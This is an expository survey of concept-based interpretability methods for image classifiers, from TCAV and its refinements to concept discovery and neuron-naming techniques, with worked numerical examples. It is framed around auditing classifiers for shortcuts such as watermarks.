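Lighting and a patient's age in a chest X-ray raise the same difficulty. A classifier might use either, but no single region can be covered up to remove it while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Better segmentation models won't help with either, though they might help with textures and patterns that fill only part of a picture, which La Rosa and Gilpin say current models still handle poorly.

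SAM 3 accepts phrases such as "cozy room", but Carion and colleagues list "cozy" among the words that people interpret differently. They also let annotators reject phrases that were too ambiguous or that nobody could locate in the image. The benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how SAM 3 handles such phrases, and an auditor who gets a mask for "old patient" has no good reason to trust it.

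## Concepts defined by example images

Kim and colleagues define a concept by a collection of example pictures, such as pictures of striped things. The pictures need no masks and don't have to come from the classifier's training data, so an auditor can test concepts that are hard to outline, such as "striped" or "shot at dusk", in the same way as "watermark". A few dozen pictures may be enough. For some of their tests, they used 30 per concept from an image search engine.

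Their method looks for the concept in the activations of one layer instead of in the pixels, so the auditor doesn't need a segmentation model. However, she needs the classifier's activations and gradients, so she can't use the method on a commercial model that returns only labels.

### From example images to a direction

The first part of the method turns the pictures into a concept activation vector (CAV):

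1. Collect pictures that show the concept, and a second set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures, and scale it to length 1.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, so that each picture is a point on a plane. The striped pictures cluster around (4, 5) and the random ones around (1, 1). If both clusters are round and equally spread out, the best boundary is the line halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins their centres. The vector from the random centre to the striped one is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the CAV, (0.6, 0.8). The linear classifier classifies a picture as striped if $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2 > 3.9$.

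The auditor can test this boundary on pictures she kept out of training. If it separates striped pictures from the others well, the layer contains information about stripes. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer of a network, while objects and people became easier in later layers.

High accuracy does not guarantee that a CAV represents the intended concept, because the CAV can pick up anything that the example pictures share and the random ones lack. One check is to sort other pictures by how closely their activations align with the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example pictures showed people in suits and ties.

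### Counting the positive derivatives

The second part of the method asks whether the class score rises when the activations move along the CAV. Let $h(a)$ be the score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations $a$, and let $v$ be the CAV. The conceptual sensitivity of image $x$ is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a + \epsilon v) - h(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

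If the gradient for a photograph is (1, −0.5), the sensitivity is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.5) = 0.2$. Moving the activations by 0.01 along the CAV would raise the zebra score by about 0.002, so this photograph counts as a positive case.

The TCAV score is the share of positive cases among the images $X_k$ of class $k$:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

In this invented example with five zebra photographs, four have a positive sensitivity, so the score is 0.8.

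| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity | Sensitivity divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.002 |
| 3 | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.0005 |

The last column shows values for the same photographs in a classifier whose derivatives are all a thousand times smaller. Stripes would have almost no effect on its zebra score, but four of the five values are still positive, so the TCAV score is still 0.8. The score measures how consistent the direction of influence is across images, but not the size of that influence. An auditor therefore can't conclude from scores of 0.9 for watermarks and 0.8 for manes that watermarks matter more. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could include the size of the sensitivities, and some later methods do this.

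### Testing against random images

Two sets of random pictures also yield a CAV. When a layer has more activations than pictures, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the two sets, and the resulting direction will have a TCAV score like any other CAV.

Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures for each run. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent influence, and they tighten the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the published code instead compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures.

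The repetition matters because a single score can be extreme by accident. In many networks, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last layer before the output, so its gradient at that layer is the same for every image. If the gradient is (0.8, −0.6) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the two are perpendicular and the concept has no effect on the class score. But if a different batch of random pictures tilts the CAV slightly to (0.61, 0.79), the sensitivity is 0.014 for every image and the TCAV score is 1. If the CAV is instead (0.59, 0.81), the sensitivity is −0.014 for every image and the TCAV score is 0.

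The test did catch some false results. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but Kim and colleagues rejected it because it was not stable. However, passing the test is weak evidence that a concept is important. If 500 scores average 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is $0.3/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.013$, so the average is about three standard errors from 0.5 and counts as significant. The 500 runs also use the same concept pictures, so they don't show whether another set of striped pictures would have given a different result.

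### The first results

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two networks trained on ImageNet. Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball". Arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested, which agreed with earlier visualisations of dumbbells with an arm holding them.

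Many of these scores are relative. For closely related concepts, such as striped, dotted and meshed textures, Kim and colleagues replaced the random pictures with pictures of the other concepts. The resulting CAV for "striped" points from the other textures towards stripes. This allows finer distinctions, but the score then depends on which alternatives the auditor chose.

They also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. For level 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the score was also fairly high for a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2, which fits the network's frequent grading of level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. This is a useful hint for repairing the network, but they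 did not remove the aneurysms or retrain the network to see whether the errors went away.

No one knows the correct scores for these networks, so Kim and colleagues also trained networks on captioned photographs, where they could estimate how much each network relied on the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these estimates.

### Adding up the influence along a CAV

TCAV did less well in a controlled test by Schrouff and colleagues. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each bar was red or green, but colour was unrelated to the label, and the network reached 100% accuracy on the test images. Its activations still contained enough information about colour to train a CAV, and colour was significant in the TCAV test for two of the three layers. The sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but the TCAV score doesn't depend on their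 size.

The size of a single derivative would not be a reliable measure of importance either. A network that is already almost certain of "zebra" may hardly react to a little more stripe, even if stripes are the reason for its certainty. Schrouff and colleagues therefore borrow the idea of integrated gradients and average the derivative along a path from a baseline $a'$ (for example, the activations for a black image) to the image's own activations $a$. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

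$$\mathrm{ICS} = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; d\alpha$$

where $h$ is now the predicted probability of the class. The first factor is the distance travelled in the direction of the concept, and the integral is the average effect per unit of distance. In the two-dimensional example, the path from (1, 1) to (4, 5) covers a distance of 5 along the CAV. If the derivative averages 0.08 on the way, the ICS is 0.4, or 40 percentage points of probability. Dividing every derivative by a thousand would reduce it to 0.0004.

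If the baseline is the image moved back by a distance $\lambda$ along the CAV, so that $a' = a - \lambda v$, the formula simplifies to $h(a) - h(a')$, so the auditor only has to compute the probability twice. She gets a global score by averaging the ICS over the images of a class.

For the bars, the ICS of colour was close to zero, and the ICS of orientation was about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones. In a network trained on ImageNet, the ball, the jersey, the floor and the hoop all had TCAV scores of 1 for "basketball", whereas the average ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, followed by the floor and the jersey. Perceived race and gender had TCAV scores of 0.91 and 0.85, but their ICS was indistinguishable from that of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

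ICS values depend on the choice of baseline. They can also fall below 0.1% when the layer is large and there are few concept pictures, because many directions then separate the pictures equally well. Creating more examples by flipping the pictures and changing their colours helped, especially in later layers.

Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether the scores help people. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Those with no explanation were right 69% of the time, those with global concept scores alone 65%, and those with both global scores and an ICS for each picture 82%. The task favours local explanations because it concerns individual pictures, many of them unusual.

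### Where in the picture the concept is

A CAV in its original form can depend on where a concept appears in the image. A convolutional layer with a grid of 7 by 7 positions and 512 channels has 25,088 activations, and the CAV has a separate weight for each. It therefore applies separate weights to lettering in the top left corner and lettering in the bottom right, even if the same channel responds to both.

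De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, remove this dependence by averaging the CAV's weights over all positions, which leaves one weight $p_i$ for each channel $i$. They also replace the linear classifier with a simpler rule, the average activations of the concept pictures minus those of the random ones. Multiplying each channel's activations $F_i$ by its weight and adding up the channels gives a map of where the network recognises the concept:

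$$M = \max\Big(0, \sum_i p_i F_i\Big)$$

An auditor can see from this map whether a CAV for "watermark" responds to the watermark or to something else, such as the sky behind it.

The map doesn't depend on the class, so it can't show what the concept contributes to the prediction. To measure that contribution, De Santis and colleagues compute integrated gradients for the layer's activations. They multiply these by the channel weights and by the map, so that only evidence in the right channels and the right place counts, then sum the result over all positions. In one photograph of an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the class score.

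The global score is the average attribution over about 200 images of a class. If a concept appears in only some of the images, as pews do in photographs of churches, the average includes only the images that contain it. Relative aggregation in Segment Attribution Tables does the same.

They tested the method with planted tags of random position and size, which made the test closer to the watermark problem than most. They trained five networks to recognise zebras, taxis and cucumbers. The tag, a letter in a coloured square ("Z", "T" or "C"), appeared on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training photographs, depending on the network. They then tested every network on photographs with the wrong tag, where networks that relied more on tags should make more mistakes.

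As the share of tagged training photographs rose, accuracy fell fastest on cucumbers, and most of the wrong answers were "taxi". The attribution of the "T" tag rose and that of the cucumber fell, matching the drop in accuracy. The TCAV scores didn't reflect this shift from object to tag, because they were high for both in nearly all networks trained with tags.

The network trained only on tagged photographs classified any image without a "T" or "C" tag as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z" tag. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag an attribution of almost zero. Because the method keeps only evidence in favour of a class, it could not have shown that the "T" and "C" tags counted against "zebra", which De Santis and colleagues worked out from the network's predictions.

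The attributions of different concepts also don't add up to the whole prediction, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" can share evidence. An auditor therefore can't subtract the attributions of the concepts she tested from the total to find out how much she has missed.

### Concepts that form more than one cluster

All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that nothing in a classifier's training makes this likely. To tell tigers, zebras, lions and cows apart, for example, a network does not need to put the two striped animals on the same side of a boundary.

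Suppose a layer has two activations, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (−1, 1) and cows at (1, −1). A straight line can separate any one of the animals from the other three, but no straight line can separate the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the plain ones (lions and cows). Both groups have an average of (0, 0), so the difference between their averages gives no direction.

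Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept as a region instead of a direction. They train a classifier with a curved boundary to decide whether a point lies closer to examples with the concept or to examples without it. The region for "striped" can therefore consist of one patch around the tigers and another around the zebras. With 200 examples of each kind, these classifiers recognised concepts in new images substantially more accurately than linear ones, especially in the later layers.

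Their global score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images whose activations lie inside the region. They compared it with the share of images in which people had marked the concept as present. On photographs of 200 bird species, that share had a correlation of 0.86 with TCAR and 0.52 with TCAV. For instance, the TCAV scores suggested an association between American crows and yellow wings.

This comparison is unfair to TCAV, because the two scores measure different things. TCAR doesn't use the class score. If a tenth of all horse photographs have a watermark and the region is accurate, the TCAR score is about 0.1, even for a classifier that ignores watermarks. TCAV measures whether more of the concept would raise the class score, which need not match how often the concept occurs. The regions handle scattered concepts well, but an auditor who wants to know what the classifier relies on needs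 to pair them with a different score.

### The CAV as a random vector

Because the CAV depends on which pictures the auditor happened to collect, one can treat it as a random vector and calculate its variance. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that this variance falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$ as the number $N$ of random pictures grows. For "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" on ImageNet, the variance of the TCAV score also fell at first, but then levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to images whose sensitivity is close to zero.

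Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, explain the effect with a simple model. For a given image, they treat the measured sensitivity as a normal random variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that it is positive is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. If $\mu$ is a twentieth of $\sigma$, this probability is 69% with 100 pictures and practically 100% with 10,000. But if $\mu$ is zero, it is 50% for any number of pictures. More data moves the measured sensitivity closer to zero without ever settling its sign, and TCAV counts only signs.

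Their remedy is to replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one. Let $\tau_i$ be the standard deviation of the sensitivity $S_i$ of image $i$, as a result of the uncertainty in the CAV. For $m$ images, the class score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

A sensitivity far from zero still counts as nearly 0 or 1, while one close to zero counts as about a half. With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measured one and no prior preference for either sign. A very large $\kappa$ gives the original TCAV score.

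For the five zebra photographs, suppose that the components of the CAV vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first photograph's gradient has length 1.12, so $\tau_1 = 0.22$ and its vote is $\Phi(0.2/0.22) \approx 0.81$ instead of 1. The other votes are 1.00, 1.00, 0.76 and 0.01, and the class score is 0.72 instead of 0.8.

In this version, the gradual vote takes the size of the sensitivity into account only relative to the uncertainty, although Schnoor and colleagues present it as a way to account for size. If every derivative shrinks a thousandfold, every $\tau_i$ shrinks with it, and the score stays at 0.72. α-TCAV gives a more stable estimate of what TCAV measures, but an auditor who wants to know how much a concept matters still needs something like ICS.

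Their advice on how to use the pictures is more practical. A common way to stabilise TCAV is to divide the pictures into several batches, train a CAV on each and average the scores. They show that, under their model, a single CAV trained on all the pictures with a suitable $\kappa$ gives the same expected score with no more variance, and they estimate the reduction at roughly a third. Tests on bird photographs, with 250 repetitions for each setting, agreed with the theory. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, though, and balancing the example pictures across species could shift the scores considerably, which smoothing does not correct.

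### Building CAVs from named masks

A picture of a striped shirt also contains a person, a wall and perhaps a window, and all of these affect the CAV. If the auditor has masks, she can leave them out. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine named segments with concept vectors in this way:

1. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill.
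2. Grounded SAM looks for each attribute in the class's images and returns masks.
3. A filter removes attributes that appear in fewer than 15% of the images, or whose masks do too little to cover the object.
4. For each remaining attribute, the program computes the average activations of 100 segments with that name and subtracts the average of 100 segments with other names. The result is the CAV.

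Elisha and colleagues isolate a segment's activations from the rest of the picture with Balasubramanian and Feizi's technique, which hides everything outside the mask at every layer. For vision transformers, they average the activations of the patches that overlap the segment. On ImageNet, their method produced CAVs for 3,602 concepts without anyone collecting example pictures.

ConEx then proceeds much like Visual-TCAV. It averages the CAV over positions, makes a map of where the concept is, and multiplies this map by a heatmap from relevance propagation. It then sums the product over all positions and averages over the images of a class to get the concept's global score.

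Elisha and colleagues tested how much the masks help by replacing their CAVs with those of other methods and leaving the rest of ConEx unchanged. They revealed the pixels of an image from most to least important and measured how quickly the class score rose. Their own CAVs scored 59.2, and CAVs built as in Visual-TCAV scored 57.0. When they deleted the pixels in the same order, where lower is better, the scores were 8.3 and 10.6. Their CAVs did modestly better on both tests, but the tests evaluate heatmaps of single images and don't show whether the global scores are right.

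The filter is a more serious problem for an audit. A watermark on a fifth of the horse photographs would appear often enough, but it doesn't cover any of the horse, and a language model is unlikely to list it as an attribute of horses. Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that their concepts may keep background artefacts out of the explanation. An auditor is looking for those artefacts, so she would have to add "watermark" to the list herself and switch off the filter. The method does accept a list written by hand, and Elisha and colleagues used a fixed list of five body parts on a benchmark of artificial birds.

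*Probing the Probes* (2025) describes another way to use masks, called Segmentation-CAVs, which keeps the example images whole and uses the masks as the training target. At each position, the method multiplies the activations by the CAV's weights and adds up the channels, which gives a map of the positions that contribute to detecting the concept. Training adjusts the weights until this map matches the mask. A CAV that detected watermarks by the sky behind them would match the masks badly, so training pushes the weights towards the watermark itself.

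Neither way of using masks works for concepts like "shot at dusk", which examples were supposed to make possible, because nobody can draw a mask for them. An auditor can use masks for watermarks and whole pictures for dusk, since both produce a direction in the same layer. But she has to choose the pictures for dusk carefully, because if most of her dusk pictures show beaches and her random ones don't, the CAV may point towards beaches.

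## Concepts found in the model first and named afterwards

An auditor who collects example pictures of stripes and dusk learns only how the classifier responds to stripes and dusk. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that there are unlimited possible concepts, and people may not ask about the ones the classifier uses. Several groups of researchers therefore look for recurring patterns in the classifier's activations first, then name them. SpRAy also leaves naming until last, but it usually groups heatmaps, while these methods group activations.

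### Clustering pieces of pictures

Ghorbani and colleagues call their method ACE, for Automated Concept-based Explanations. It explains one class at a time. They ran it on 100 ImageNet classes with these steps:

1. Take 50 training photographs of the class and divide each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar neighbouring pixels. The coarse segments can contain a whole object, and the fine ones a texture.
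2. Resize each segment to the classifier's input size, with grey padding around it, and record its activations at a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations, and keep only the 40 segments nearest to the centre of each cluster.
4. Drop clusters that come from too few photographs or have too few members.
5. Use the segments in each remaining cluster as the example pictures for a CAV, and compute its TCAV score.

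No one has to collect or label examples, and the output is a ranked list of clusters that a person can look at. For police vans, the highest-scoring clusters included the tyres and the police logo, while the asphalt under the van was unimportant.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the clusters matter to the classifier by pasting segments from a class's four most important clusters at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier labelled more than 80% of these images correctly. It could recognize "zebra" from patches of zebra skin without the animal's shape. This is good evidence that the clusters contain something the classifier uses, because the test relies on the classifier's labels rather than human opinion.

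The ranking of concepts by importance is less reliable. The cluster with the highest TCAV score for "basketball" showed players' jerseys rather than the ball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they inspected. But TCAV scores don't measure how strongly a concept influences the prediction, and when Schrouff and colleagues used a measure that does, the ball ranked above the jersey.

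Step 4 is a bigger problem for an audit. ACE keeps a cluster only if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and outnumber the photographs, or if there are more than twice as many segments as photographs. Suppose that 10 of the 50 horse photographs have a watermark. Ten is less than a quarter of 50, so the watermark cluster would need more than 100 segments, or over ten per watermarked photograph. A small mark is unlikely to be cut into that many pieces, even at three scales, so ACE would probably discard the cluster. The rule does remove incidental segments, such as a patch of grass from a single photograph, as Ghorbani and colleagues intended, but it can also remove a shortcut that appears in few photographs.

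### Splitting one crop into several concepts

In ACE, a segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows both a mane and part of a watermark. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, instead describe each piece of a picture as a sum of concepts. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". They traced the label to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in photographs of people shovelling snow or earth.

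The published version, *CRAFT* (2023), uses rectangular crops in place of segments, since the grey padding in ACE may itself affect the activations. The crops come from photographs that the classifier assigns to the class, whether or not it is right, because an explanation based only on correct predictions could miss biases. For a convolutional network, the method averages the activations over all positions in the crop. The result is a table $A$ with one row per crop and one column per channel, and none of its entries is negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables, also without negative entries, that solve

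$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| A - U W^\top \|_F^2$$

where the double bars with the subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each column of $W$ is a concept, expressed as a direction in the activations, and each row of $U$ states how much of every concept a crop contains.

Here is an invented example with three crops, three channels and two concepts:

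$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first crop contains two units of the first concept, (2, 1, 0), and the second crop contains one unit of the second concept, (0, 1, 3). The third crop contains one unit of each. If the auditor sees a mane in the first crop, lettering in the second and both in the third, she can name the two concepts. A clustering method would have had to assign the third crop to only one of them.

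The answer isn't always unique. Suppose the second crop were missing, so that lettering appeared only next to a mane. Then (2, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 3) would reproduce the remaining two crops exactly, as would the original pair, so the second concept could come out as either "lettering" or "mane with lettering". Small crops help because some will probably contain the watermark without the horse.

### How much each discovered concept matters

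CRAFT replaces the TCAV score with a measure from sensitivity analysis, the total Sobol index. A program multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number, rebuilds the activations, and records the class score $Y$. Writing $M_{\sim i}$ for the random multipliers of all concepts except concept $i$, the index is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

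which is the share of the variation that remains, on average, when every other concept stays fixed. Take the third crop, and suppose that the class score is half the first channel plus the third. With multipliers $m_1$ and $m_2$ the score is $m_1 + 3m_2$. If both multipliers are uniform between 0 and 1, the indices are 1/10 for the mane and 9/10 for the lettering.

An index of this kind can detect redundant evidence, which removing one segment at a time may miss. Suppose either the mane or the lettering is enough for a full score, and a program switches each on or off with equal probability. Both then have an index of 2/3, although removing either alone from the complete picture doesn't change the score. However, the index has no sign, so a score of $m_1 - 3m_2$ gives the same 1/10 and 9/10. An auditor who wants to write that watermarks raise the horse score has to check the direction separately.

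Fel and colleagues compared ranking concepts by Sobol index with ranking them by TCAV score. They rebuilt the activations using only the most important concepts, or using all the others. The class score changed faster when concepts were ranked by Sobol index.

An auditor can also make a heatmap for a single concept. The program calculates how much of the concept a new photograph contains, and then how that amount depends on each pixel. Any standard heatmap method can do the second calculation if it targets the amount of the concept instead of the class score. As with the maps in Visual-TCAV, the auditor can then check whether the heatmap for the pattern she named "lettering" covers the letters.

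Some concepts remain a jumble. For these, CRAFT takes the tenth of the crops that contain most of the concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits it into sub-concepts. In one test, people had to find the one crop out of five that came from a different concept of the same class. Machine learning experts succeeded 70% of the time with the original concepts and 75% with the sub-concepts. For people with no such background, the figures were 61% and 67%, and only this second difference was statistically significant. (CRAFT has also been through a user study on whether its explanations help people predict a network's labels.)

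### Dictionaries with thousands of entries

A factorisation for one class has only a few dozen concepts; ACE and CRAFT both typically use 25. A sparse autoencoder learns a much larger set for pictures of every kind. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a long list of amounts $z$, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activations as

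$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $b$ is a constant. The directions do the job of the columns of $W$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and limits how many amounts may differ from zero.

In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with 8,192 concepts on CLIP's activations for small image patches, with about 12 concepts active per patch. They also trained the first part of the concept list to reconstruct the activations without the rest, so the early concepts tend to be broad and the later ones specific. They then looked for broad concepts that could be parents of specific ones. A broad concept becomes the parent if nearly all of the specific concept's activation falls on patches where the broad one is also active. For example, "ship boat" is the parent of "sailboat".

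Paid annotators, five per concept, looked at the regions that most strongly activated about 1,000 of these concepts. They rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent. When Wittenmayer and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from about 4,000 concepts to 16,000, classifiers built on the concepts became more accurate, but the concepts scored lower on a measure of consistency.

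*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests whether sparse autoencoders recover concepts that people have already named. The autoencoder processed activations from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, without concept labels. It matched the categories in ADE20K better than three simpler ways of decomposing activations on almost every measure. On ecological images, it found parts of animals' anatomy without part labels. These results are encouraging, but matching ADE20K's categories only shows that an autoencoder can find concepts people have already listed. Evidence of discovery has to come from patterns that nobody has listed, which are much harder to score.

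Both of these studies also decompose a general-purpose network. Wittenmayer and colleagues built a classifier by training a new final layer on their concepts. It reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 80.2% of a similar layer on CLIP's ordinary activations. But an auditor who has to approve somebody else's horse classifier would need to train an autoencoder on that classifier's own activations to learn what it relies on.

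### Better pieces make better groups

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) returned to clustering segments, but used the Segment Anything Model to outline them. Its method, HU-MCD, masks the image around each segment and does the masking inside the network, with a modified version of Balasubramanian and Feizi's technique, so it needs no grey padding or rescaling. It represents each concept as a small set of directions that together describe a cluster, which allows for more variety than a single direction.

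The method also keeps an account of what it has failed to explain. It splits an image's activations $a$ into one portion $a_k$ for each concept and a remainder $a_\perp$ that fits none of them. If only a weighted sum with weights $w$ separates the layer from the class score, then

$$w \cdot a = \sum_k w \cdot a_k + w \cdot a_\perp$$

so the contributions add up exactly (apart from any constant in the score). An auditor can read off how much of the score the discovered concepts leave out, which she cannot do with the overlapping concepts of Visual-TCAV. A large remainder would tell her to keep looking, though not what to look for. The calculation works only for layers that linear operations alone connect to the output.

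Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people a photograph with one region highlighted and five groups of examples, all from the same class, and asked which group the region belonged to. They compared HU-MCD with ACE and with MCD, the method that they had adapted:

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right group chosen | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
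| Recognisable, with a description of its own | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

Random choice would give 20%, and the researchers excluded participants who scored lower. The last row leaves out concepts that a participant described in the same words as another concept in the question. MCD loses the most in that row because its concepts for a class tend to resemble each other.

The improvement is large, though the study covered only ten classes, and participants still could not recognise a third of the concepts. For the class "tailed frog", HU-MCD found a group of human hands, which would have interested an auditor because few people would have listed hands as a frog concept. The watermark might be harder to find, since HU-MCD ignores segments that cover less than 1% of the picture, or about 500 pixels at the usual input size.

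### A name from the best overlap

Someone still has to say what each pattern shows. In the study of ACE, 30 people described clusters in one word, and on average 56% of them chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people chose "human" or "person" and 8 chose "face" or "head". The choice between these labels could matter in an audit of bias.

Bau and colleagues proposed a way to name patterns without asking anyone. Their Network Dissection names a network's individual units, which are channels of a layer, by comparing where each unit is active with the labelled masks in Broden. For unit $k$, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. The positions above the threshold, enlarged to the size of the image $x$, form a mask $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the mask that people drew for concept $c$, the score is

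$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cut-off as surprisingly low and notes that only a small fraction of units reach it even in the best-performing network. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 pixels, horses cover 40,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both. The score is 2,000/48,000, or 0.042, so the unit counts as a horse detector although 80% of its active area lies outside horses. However, the cut-off is low because a unit's mask covers only 0.5% of all pixels. If sky covers 10%, a unit that responded only to sky would score no more than 0.05.

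The method has two other limits. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that responds to something missing from Broden will score badly on every name. A good overlap shows what a unit responds to, but not whether the classifier uses that unit for the class in question.

### Names that fit only the strongest examples

The 0.5% threshold means that a name describes a unit only at its most active. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP to match a list of words to the images that most activate a unit, so it needs no masks. Its names fit the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% and top 5% showed quite different things, only loosely related to the name. Names of colours fit these larger sets better than names of objects did.

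*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a unit that is most active on images of snow and less active on images of dogs. Other naming methods identified only the snow. An auditor who saw an important unit in a dog classifier labeled "snow" might report that the classifier uses snowy backgrounds as a shortcut, even though many of the images where the unit affects the output show dogs.

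An explanation of a neuron needs to cover its lower activations too, because *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that a network uses several ranges of activation in its decisions. Each range can be named separately, but the names for the weakest range are mostly defaults such as "sky or blue". *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) concludes that these weakest activations have no specific role.

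### Names from a language model

A language model can suggest names that aren't on a predefined list. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a loop with an image generator. For each unit, the loop starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. The language model receives the names with their scores and proposes a new one. The image generator then makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on these pictures becomes the new name's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best names, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the unit's name. For one unit, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final name was "weightlifting".

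LINE averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84 on *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark that generates pictures of a proposed name and checks whether they activate the unit more than control pictures do. A score of 0.5 is chance. For 25% of units, the winning name came from the language model rather than the ImageNet list, which supports the view that a fixed vocabulary leaves out some concepts.

The benchmark suits LINE unusually well because both score a name by generating pictures of it, by default with the same image generator. LINE's scores fell with a different generator but stayed above the other methods' scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues also ran a test without generated pictures. Across a whole dataset, they correlated each unit's activation with SigLIP's score for how well each image matched the unit's name. LINE had the highest average correlation, about 0.05. They argue from this test that their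 names fit the full range of a unit's activations, but the correlation seems far too weak to support that, even allowing for errors in SigLIP's scores.

LINE can still be limited by its starting vocabulary, a problem it was designed to avoid. One unit in its tests responded to graduation attire, but the initial ImageNet names were so unrelated that the loop never reached that concept. For medical or satellite images, the language model and the image generator may lack the right concepts entirely.

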